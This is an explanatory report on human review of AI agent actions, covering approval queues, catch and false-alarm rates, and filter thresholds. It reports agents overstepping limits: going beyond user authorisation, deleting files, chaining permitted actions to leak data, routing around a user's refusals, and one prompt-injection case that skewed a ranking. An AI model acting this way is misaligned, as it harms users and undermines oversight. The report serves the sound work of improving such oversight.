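# Designing queues, batches and approval screens for human review of AI agent actions

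## What a reviewer of agent actions does, and how to measure it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out tasks. It can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or change records in a database. Some of those actions delete data, publish it or cost money, so many agent products let a person, the reviewer, allow or refuse an action beforehand or inspect it afterwards. A queue consists of the items awaiting a decision and the rule for which comes next. A batch is a group of items that the reviewer handles in one run. Whether the reviewer stops a harmful item depends on their knowledge and attention, and on the designer's choices about how many items arrive, in what order, and with what information beside them.

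Requests for approval are common in commercial products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and four of them asked the user for decisions at least sometimes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. They could not set any permission policy for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

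### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an unfamiliar project working, and the agent proposes to run `python3 setup.py`. The software around the model first checks the command against stored rules, which forbid some actions and allow others without asking anyone. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in its developer documentation that a request reaches a person only if no earlier rule has settled it.

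At that point the agent stops. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this pause in four steps. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool; it returns the pending request with a saved state; the application approves or rejects the request; and the same run resumes from the saved state. Because the state can be stored, the answer may come from the developer two seconds later or from a colleague the next morning. An approval prompt (a request that pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses an action) can therefore become one entry in a long queue.

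The person now sees the tool's name, here a label for the command line, and its input, one short line of text that looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this same command as an example of an uninformative prompt, because approving it authorises whatever code the script contains and the prompt shows none of that code.

An application built on Anthropic's tools can let the reviewer approve the agent's command, edit it first, approve it and all matching future commands, refuse it with a reason, suggest an alternative, or give the agent a new instruction. For counting, each of these responses means either that the action runs as the agent proposed it or that the reviewer has stopped it.

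After an approval, the agent continues with the command's result. After a refusal, it usually continues too and may try another route to the same goal, so refusing one action does not necessarily prevent the harm. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped sending requests and kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set.

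### Reviewing an action, a plan or finished work

The approval just described is review before an action, which Claude Code offers as Manual mode. Anthropic also documents a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and normally edits no source files until the person accepts it. The person can let the work run, check each edit by hand, or send the plan back. In acceptEdits mode, the agent changes files in its working folder without asking, and the person reads the changes afterwards. Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have started in auto mode, where a second model screens the actions and the person sees far fewer prompts.

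Review before an action can prevent harm altogether, but the reviewer sees only part of what the agent is doing. For example, an agent might have permission to read a customer file and to post in a public channel. Each step is acceptable alone, but doing one after the other leaks the customer's data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about such cases. Reviewers who approve single actions cannot spot them, and reviewers with a full log can do so only if they reconstruct the sequence. A plan lets reviewers see the steps together, but the agent may depart from it at the first obstacle.

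Reviewers have the most evidence after the work is finished, because they can inspect the files and results, though by then nobody can recall a message that has been sent. The evidence also helps only if they look in the right place. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents' code. Participants tested the code and looked at its output, but they did not run the particular check that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Reviewers' success therefore has to be measured directly, not inferred from their visible effort or their own sense of having checked.

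People combine these forms of review. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of practitioners reported interrupting or redirecting an agent while it works, 52% checking the result at the end, and 31% going through changes step by step. About half also reported setting limits before the agent starts. These are self-reports, so they show which kinds of review people believe they do but don't measure how well they do them.

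### Deciding what counts as a bad item

To measure how many bad actions a reviewer stops, evaluators must first decide which actions are bad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a user study that assessed each action by whether the assigned task authorised it and whether it matched the participant's own preference. These standards can conflict. For example, booking an airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want the agent to ask first.

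Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for risk and reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the misses a test records may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion. A team can limit this problem by writing down its standard before the test and scoring contested items separately.

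### Catch rate, false alarm rate and the threshold between them

Once every item is labeled bad or acceptable, two rates describe a reviewer's yes-or-no decisions. The catch rate, H, is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and psychologists call it the hit rate. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer stops. Prevalence, the share of items in the queue that are bad, is a property of the queue.

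A high catch rate proves little by itself, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every bad action. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures a reviewer's ability to tell bad actions from good ones separately from their readiness to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems.

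The theory works as follows. Each item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Bad items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, since some harmful commands look dull and some harmless ones look alarming. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain level, the decision threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for bad items and for acceptable ones, in units of standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

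d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell bad actions from good ones. The threshold measure c is 0 for a reviewer who leans neither way, positive for one reluctant to object, and negative for one who objects readily.

A reviewer who catches 80% of bad items with 10% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and a c of 0.22. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object but can still tell good items from bad equally well, d′ stays the same. A drop in the catch rate to 60% then implies a false alarm rate of about 3%, and c rises to 0.81. The table applies both settings to a queue of 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and adds a reviewer who refuses 3.6% of items at random without reading any.

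| Reviewer | d′ | c | Bad items stopped (of 10) | Acceptable items stopped (of 990) | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 2.1 | 0.22 | 8 | 99 | 89.3% |
| Higher threshold | 2.1 | 0.81 | 6 | 30 | 96.4% |
| Refuses at random | 0 | 1.80 | 0.4 on average | 36 | 96.4% |

Even the reviewer with the lower threshold is usually wrong to object, since only 8 of the 107 items they stop are bad. This happens because bad items are rare, and it helps explain why people who review for rare problems gradually approve more.

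The distinction matters because a catch rate can fall for two reasons that need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors who detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in threshold, and remedies for that would not help inspectors who had become less able to see the faults. The same reasoning applies to reviewing a trace, the record of an agent's steps, reasons and results. A long and diligent-looking trace could make errors harder to recognise, lowering d′, or make the reviewer more doubtful of everything, lowering c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) frames its hypotheses in these terms, although the overseers it studies are language models and the results may not carry over to people.

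The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with equal spread for bad and acceptable items. If the spreads differ, d′ will shift with the reviewer's threshold even when their ability hasn't changed. Graded confidence ratings can be used to test this assumption, but yes-or-no decisions can't. In a small test, a reviewer may also stop all or none of the bad or acceptable items, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of items stopped and 1 to the number shown, separately for bad and acceptable items. A reviewer who stops five bad items out of five then scores 5.5/6, or 92%.

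### Where the threshold ought to be

No single threshold is right for every queue. A reviewer should object when the expected gain from stopping a bad item exceeds the expected loss from stopping a good one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the resulting rule. With p for prevalence, the reviewer should object once the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad item as from an acceptable one, where

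β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

At a prevalence of 1%, the first factor is 99. If the stakes on both sides are equal, β* is also 99, and the example reviewer, with a d′ of 2.1, does best by catching only about one bad item in seven while raising almost no false alarms. If the stakes attached to a bad item are 99 times as large, β* falls to 1, and the best setting catches about 86% of bad items but also stops 14% of acceptable ones.

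A low catch rate can be a sensible response to the consequences that the reviewer personally faces. A developer feels each interruption immediately, while the harm from a leaked password may fall on an employer or a customer. Training people to recognise dangerous commands would then address only part of the problem, because the reviewer's threshold depends on incentives as well as knowledge.

### Why the approval percentage reveals neither rate

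Product logs easily yield the share of prompts that users approve. In terms of the measures above,

share approved = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

This single equation has three unknowns, so reviewers who work very differently can have the same approval rate. In the table, the careful reviewer with a high threshold and the reviewer who reads nothing both approve 96.4% of items, but the careful reviewer stops six of the ten bad items and the other usually stops none.

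According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. Anthropic infers from the first figure that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The inference may well be correct, but the approval rate can't establish it. If 1% of prompts were bad, the 30 refusals in every 1,000 could include all ten bad ones or none. The figure for plans is also ambiguous, because people may read plans more closely or plans may contain more that users want to change. A separate Anthropic experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence because it measured a catch rate directly, but it lacks the matching false alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

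### What radiology, content moderation and code review can lend

People in other occupations have long had the same task of going through many items in limited time to find the few with a serious fault. Radiologists read scans for signs of disease, content moderators judge posts against a platform's rules, and code reviewers read a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared program. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where people tend to miss a larger share of targets because targets are rare. Code review fits this pattern of rare targets less well, since reviewers often ask for small changes to work that is basically sound.

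Radiology also shows how measurement can change a field's practice. In 1949 the radiologist Garland drew attention to colleagues who classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers traced part of it to differing thresholds. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

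The comparison weakens when the reviewer is the agent's own user. A radiologist has specialist training and reads scans as a job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an agent's user as having to pursue a goal through the system and oversee it at the same time. Every refusal delays the user's own work, and the prompts interrupt whatever else the user is doing. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Findings from the other fields should transfer better to a company where dedicated staff review agent actions, because their working day resembles a moderator's.

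Mistakes in agent review are also less likely to come to light than mistakes in radiology, content moderation or code review. A biopsy or later scan can show that a radiologist missed a tumour, a user can appeal against a moderator's decision, and a defect missed in code review may surface as a bug. A refused command never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm, and an approved one may cause damage that no one connects with the approval. A team that runs agents may therefore know its exact approval percentage but not its catch rate, unless it plants known bad items in the queue.

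## How often people catch harmful agent actions

Anthropic planted known bad items in an experiment it published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the experiment measured.

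Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that replaces most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including all but six of the ones the testers stopped.

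The human catch rate also depended on when the command appeared. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped about 5%. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

With 1,053 separate decisions, chance could move the overall catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. The missing false alarm rate matters more. If the testers refused ordinary prompts 3% of the time, as Claude Code users do in general, a catch rate of 17% would imply a d′ of about 0.9. If false alarms stayed at 3% while the catch rate fell to 5% late in a session, d′ would drop to about 0.2, and people could by then barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. But if false alarms also fell, to 0.5%, d′ would stay at about 0.9, and the testers would only have become more reluctant to object.

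### Objections to the experiment

The testers had little to lose because the code was not theirs. Someone who regards a test environment as disposable may reasonably approve a command that would alarm them on a work computer. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful and raised the catch rate. Their expertise is uncertain, since the announcement calls them professional testers while a chart from Anthropic calls them paid developers.

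But developers report similar habits in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the rest to say they often approved at least one type this way (61% against 67%, a gap that could be chance). Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types.

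The survey relies on self-reports, and approving a routine command without checking it differs from approving a dangerous one. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that owning the code solves the problem. The experiment supports the conclusion that people doing routine coding for pay miss most blatantly dangerous commands, but it does not show that a developer protecting their own production database would catch only 13.6%.

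Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check. Its announcement does not list the planted commands, and the 89% depends heavily on which commands were chosen. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the check on infrastructure tasks that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk vague. That version missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, partly because it did not examine edits to files inside the project.

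Despite this objection, the comparison on the planted commands is still valid, because the check and the testers faced the same ones. The human result also holds, at least in direction, because blatant commands should have been easier for the testers to catch. But the test doesn't support the general claim that the check stops about nine in ten dangerous actions. Anthropic conceded in the earlier post that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and its August announcement still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

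The decline over a session is the experiment's least well-supported finding. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, or whose tasks made the agent ask more often. This would not be a problem if the experimenters had timed the planted command at random and everyone had completed a session of the same length, but the announcement does not describe how they chose the timing.

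Code review provides better evidence that individuals change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed code changes in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

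Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved during those months. Reviewing a code change also takes longer and is more deliberate than answering a prompt. Their data make habituation, the weakening of attention to something seen many times, a plausible cause of the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but do not prove it. The low figure is still fair for people who were 50 prompts into a session, but it does not follow that they would have caught 17% after a rest.

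### Catch rates in independent experiments

Experiments by researchers outside the AI companies have found higher catch rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the bad requests and 8% of the acceptable ones. People who used the best of the four interfaces stopped 76% of the bad requests and 14% of the acceptable ones.

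People did better still in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one group of this preregistered experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. They stopped 60% of the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task, and 6% of those the task required.

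Catch rates for individual actions varied widely around the average. Only 12% of participants stopped the agent from calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but 79% stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. Many people may have welcomed the phone call. A study's catch rate therefore depends heavily on which bad actions the experimenters choose.

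People who reviewed finished work caught a smaller share than people in either of these experiments. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* found and fixed 28 of 71 (39%) faults that the supplied tests did not reveal. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

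| Study | Reviewers | Bad items | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers in coding sessions | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% | 8% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 60% | 6% |
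| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 programmers checking finished code | Hidden faults in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% | Not reported |

For the two experiments with both rates, pooling each experiment's participants gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the volunteers with the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the people supervising the simulated day. These reviewers could tell bad actions from good ones to a useful degree, but still let through between 40% and 55% of the bad ones.

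Several differences could explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse. In both of the other experiments, participants had nothing to do but judge the agent's requests, and a large share of those requests were bad. The sessions were short (about 20 minutes in one and 11 in the other), and the simulated day described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers were busy with coding work and saw a single dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. Developers use agents in a similar way, so 13.6% is probably a better guide to everyday coding than 60%, even though Anthropic's experiment is reported in less detail. The higher figures suggest how well people can do when they expect trouble and have little else to do.

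People who are not asked to judge anything notice even less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants everyday and professional tasks to complete with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking of job candidates. When the only safeguard was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. This suggests that people absorbed in a task will seldom become suspicious of an agent unprompted. The study does not replicate Anthropic's result, because it measured noticing rather than decisions to approve.

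### Actions that no one reviews in ordinary use

A catch rate covers only the actions a person sees, and many Claude Code users have set it to show them fewer. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Rules that allow any shell command were in use by 5%, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

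62% of users had at some point either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This figure overstates regular use because it includes people who did so only once. The share of interactive sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed, 25%, is a better measure. If people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in the remaining sessions and none in the bypassed ones, the overall catch rate would be about 10%, before counting the effect of allow-rules.

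These habits also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. Users who write rules for the commands they trust remove many easy approvals from the count, and users who are tired of prompts may drop out of it entirely. The rate covers only the remaining prompts and the people who still receive them. Anthropic reported 93% in its earlier post, but the rise could come from a change in which prompts appear as easily as from a change in how carefully people read them.

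Anthropic also looked for damage in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each one on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

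Flagged sessions are a selected sample, and the selection alone could produce this gap. For example, the safety system might flag 10 per 1,000 manual sessions but 30 per 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and in how careful they were. In a manual session, an allow-rule may also have let the harmful action through before anyone saw it.

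The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that auto mode more than halves the likelihood of serious harm. But if the grading model's judgments are correct, sessions under manual approval sometimes end in serious damage that nobody requested.

### Reports of damaged files

Public accounts of such damage give some idea of how review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, from April 2026, analyses 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The reports consist of 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Among the cases of harm and the attacks where the outcome was known, 40% caused at least some irreversible damage.

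The researchers traced the causes to the model, the software around it and the user's review, and a report could have more than one cause. The user's review was a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the action ran under automatic approval, typically because the user had switched to a mode that allows everything. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not show what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both, so the two counts add up to more than 105.

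These numbers cannot give a catch rate, because people publish accounts of deleted files but rarely of a command they refused in time. Dramatic losses also attract more posts than small ones. An AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its output and defined the categories from 100 reports they had labelled themselves. The proportions are still informative about the failures that became public. Automatic approval was involved in about three-quarters of the cases where review contributed to the failure, and a clearer prompt would not have helped where no prompt appeared. Users had often turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

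## Deciding which actions go to a person

People who get hundreds of approval prompts in a session read them badly or switch them off, so a designer has to choose which actions deserve a person's attention. The designer can let an action run, let it run but log it for later review, block it, or escalate it, meaning a person decides whether it runs.

### Sorting actions by severity, reversibility and likelihood of error

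The first step is to sort actions by how much damage they could do. A team can use a scale like the one Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions. On that scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the command. For example, `git reset --hard` discards any work that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history, which could be nothing or a day's effort. Anthropic's automated check therefore looks at the state of the project before evaluating the command. Even when an action is reversible, someone has to notice the mistake in time. A wrong price in an online shop takes seconds to correct, but some customers may already have paid it.

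The likelihood of error is harder to judge. Evidence includes the agent's record on similar actions, an automated risk score, and whether the user requested the action or the agent initiated it. The table applies these factors to invented cases.

| Action | Damage if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Chance of error | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a project with a saved history | Small | Yes | Moderate | Allow |
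| Correct an address in a database that keeps old versions | Small | Yes, if they notice | Low | Allow and log |
| Email a price quotation to a customer | Moderate | No | Moderate | Escalate |
| Upload passwords to an outside site | Severe | No | High | Block |

The order of the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts absolute prohibitions before automatic permissions and, like Claude Code, leaves a person only the actions that the rules neither prohibit nor permit. This is a safe default for unfamiliar actions, but each new tool adds to the queue until somebody writes a rule for it.

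Published rules differ in how readily they send actions to a person. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is too low, it is irreversible, or it costs more than a set budget. This rule is easy to audit, but because sending a message is irreversible, every trivial status update would need approval. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when agents should ask, sends fewer actions to a person. Under its instructions, reaching a point of commitment is not enough reason to ask a human, and an internal, reversible, well-supported action should go ahead.

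Some companies don't let auto mode approve contact with other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, also forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything inside it.

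### The expected cost of asking

A person is worth asking when the harm they would prevent outweighs their time and the good actions they would stop by mistake. Let p be the probability that this particular action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and W the loss from stopping an acceptable one. T is the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and the delay to the agent. H and F are the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate. The expected costs are:

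allow: pL

block: (1 − p)W

escalate: T + p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FW

The best option is the one with the lowest cost. Escalating beats allowing when pHL > T + (1 − p)FW.

Suppose a review takes two minutes, a harmful action takes 600 minutes to put right, and stopping an acceptable one wastes 10. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 60% of bad actions and stops 6% of good ones, as people did when supervising a simulated day in the user study of permission policies. Escalating then loses the least time on average when the probability of harm is between about 0.7% and 3%. Below that range the action should run without review, and above it the software should block the action without asking.

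The range depends heavily on the reviewer. If two-minute reviews caught only 13.6% of bad actions, with 3% false alarms, asking would not be the cheapest choice at any probability. It would be worthwhile only if a review took about a minute or less. The range also depends on the harm. If the harm costs ten times as much, both limits of the range fall to about a tenth of their previous values.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar limit for people who check AI-written drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below this limit would take 352 audited drafts with no errors.

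Lijo also finds that it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. When errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile either way, underestimating the rate tenfold causes almost five times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold. This favours asking for review in doubtful cases. However, the model treats each check separately, whereas in a busy queue an unnecessary check also delays and tires the reviewer before the next item.

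### A day with 5,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, which is full-time work for more than five people. Now suppose an automatic filter flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and 2% of the rest. That leaves about 109 actions to review, of which 8% are harmful, compared with 0.2% of all actions. One person could spend two minutes on each and finish in 3.6 hours.

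| Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful actions stopped when people review all 5,000 | Harmful actions stopped when they review the 109 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 8.1 |

If the catch rate stayed the same, the reviewer would stop a tenth fewer harmful actions with the filter. To break even, the filter has to raise the catch rate from 13.6% to just over 15%. A larger gain is likely, because the reviewer has four times as long for each item and harmful actions are about 40 times as common in the queue. A reviewer who catches 5% of harmful actions late in a long session would stop one every two days, but would stop more than five a day if the shorter queue raised their catch rate to 60%.

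The review time saved depends on how many actions the filter flags. Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. In a day of 5,000 actions, that would leave 500 for review, or nearly 17 hours of work at two minutes each.

Blocking all 109 flagged actions would stop nine of the ten harmful ones, more than any reviewer in the table. A reviewer helps by approving some of the 100 acceptable actions that the filter flagged by mistake. Under the assumptions above and with a catch rate of 60%, review is worthwhile only if blocking an acceptable action wastes at least 25 minutes.

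Auto mode normally blocks an action instead of asking the user about it. According to Anthropic, a mistaken block does little harm because the agent usually finds a safer route by itself or asks the user for permission. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

### Responsibility for what the filter misses

The tenth harmful action runs without anyone seeing it, and a reviewer cannot fairly be held responsible for an action they had no chance to refuse. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable for him because he decides which actions go unseen and checks every step by hand when an agent touches production systems, but an employee whose company chose the filter did not make that decision.

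Whoever chose the filter and its threshold should be responsible for the harmful actions it misses, and should know how much harm they have accepted. One missed action per working day is about 250 a year. If the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions the filter sends them, they would let through another 3.6 a day, so improving the review could prevent more harm than improving the filter.

Reviewers can search the log for misses afterwards, but random sampling finds rare ones slowly. A sample of 100 from the 4,891 unflagged actions has only a 2% chance of including the harmful one. By the method Lijo uses, it would take about 3,000 audits with no harmful action among them to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged actions are harmful. Auditing mainly the severe actions that scored just below the threshold is more productive, with a smaller random sample to reveal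 kinds of harm that the filter does not recognise.

### Waiting time and reviewer capacity

A queue can become slow well before the reviewer runs out of time. In the simplest model, items arrive at random for a single reviewer, who takes them in order and spends a varying amount of time on each. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction u of the day, then

mean wait = mean review time × u / (1 − u)

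With two-minute reviews, an item waits an average of eight minutes before its review starts if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 38 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. The wait grows steeply because a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear the backlog after several items arrive together. If two reviewers share a queue and are each busy 80% of the time, the average wait falls to about 3.6 minutes.

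The reviewer of the 109 flagged items is busy for 45% of an eight-hour day, so items wait less than two minutes. If the filter flagged 4% of acceptable actions instead of 2%, the reviewer would be busy for 87% of the day and items would wait about 13 minutes. At 5%, each day's reviews would take 8.6 hours, so the backlog would grow every day. The model is a rough guide because agents often send requests in bursts, which lengthens waits, and an agent that pauses for an answer sends no more requests until it gets one.

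Reviewers under pressure may look less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled.

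The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. Perhaps human review had been preventing few serious faults, or the automated reviewers caught the faults that people would have caught. But He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and incidents, so the study is stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against gradual damage. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and monitor how much code people no longer read.

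### Adjusting the filter to the length of the queue

Content moderators have the same capacity problem on a far larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds for a post's estimated harm. Software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

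Fixed thresholds send too many posts to people on a busy day and too few on a quiet one. They also rely on average harm, which can hide large differences within a category. For example, most changes to a configuration file may be harmless while a few shut down a service. A reviewer who can tell the harmful changes from the harmless ones is more useful here than in a category where every action is mildly harmful.

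Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a post to the queue only if the expected loss that a review would avoid exceeds the harm from the delay it would cause. The loss depends on how wrong the automatic decision is likely to be and how long the post will stay in circulation. They estimate the harm from delay by the number of similar posts already waiting. In the terms used above, T rises with the length of the queue, so the expected loss must be larger to justify asking a person when reviewers are busy.

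The paper proves that relying only on AI or only on people can produce an average excess loss that grows at least in proportion to a post's maximum lifetime. Under the paper's rule, this loss grows no faster than the square root of the lifetime. The rule also performed substantially better in simulations than rules that ignored congestion.

The proof assumes that human review always reveals the truth, but catch rates for agent actions show that reviewers miss some problems. A paused agent action also can't do damage while it waits for review, as a harmful post can, though the user loses time. The model fits better when people review logged actions afterward, since any harm may spread until somebody reads the log.

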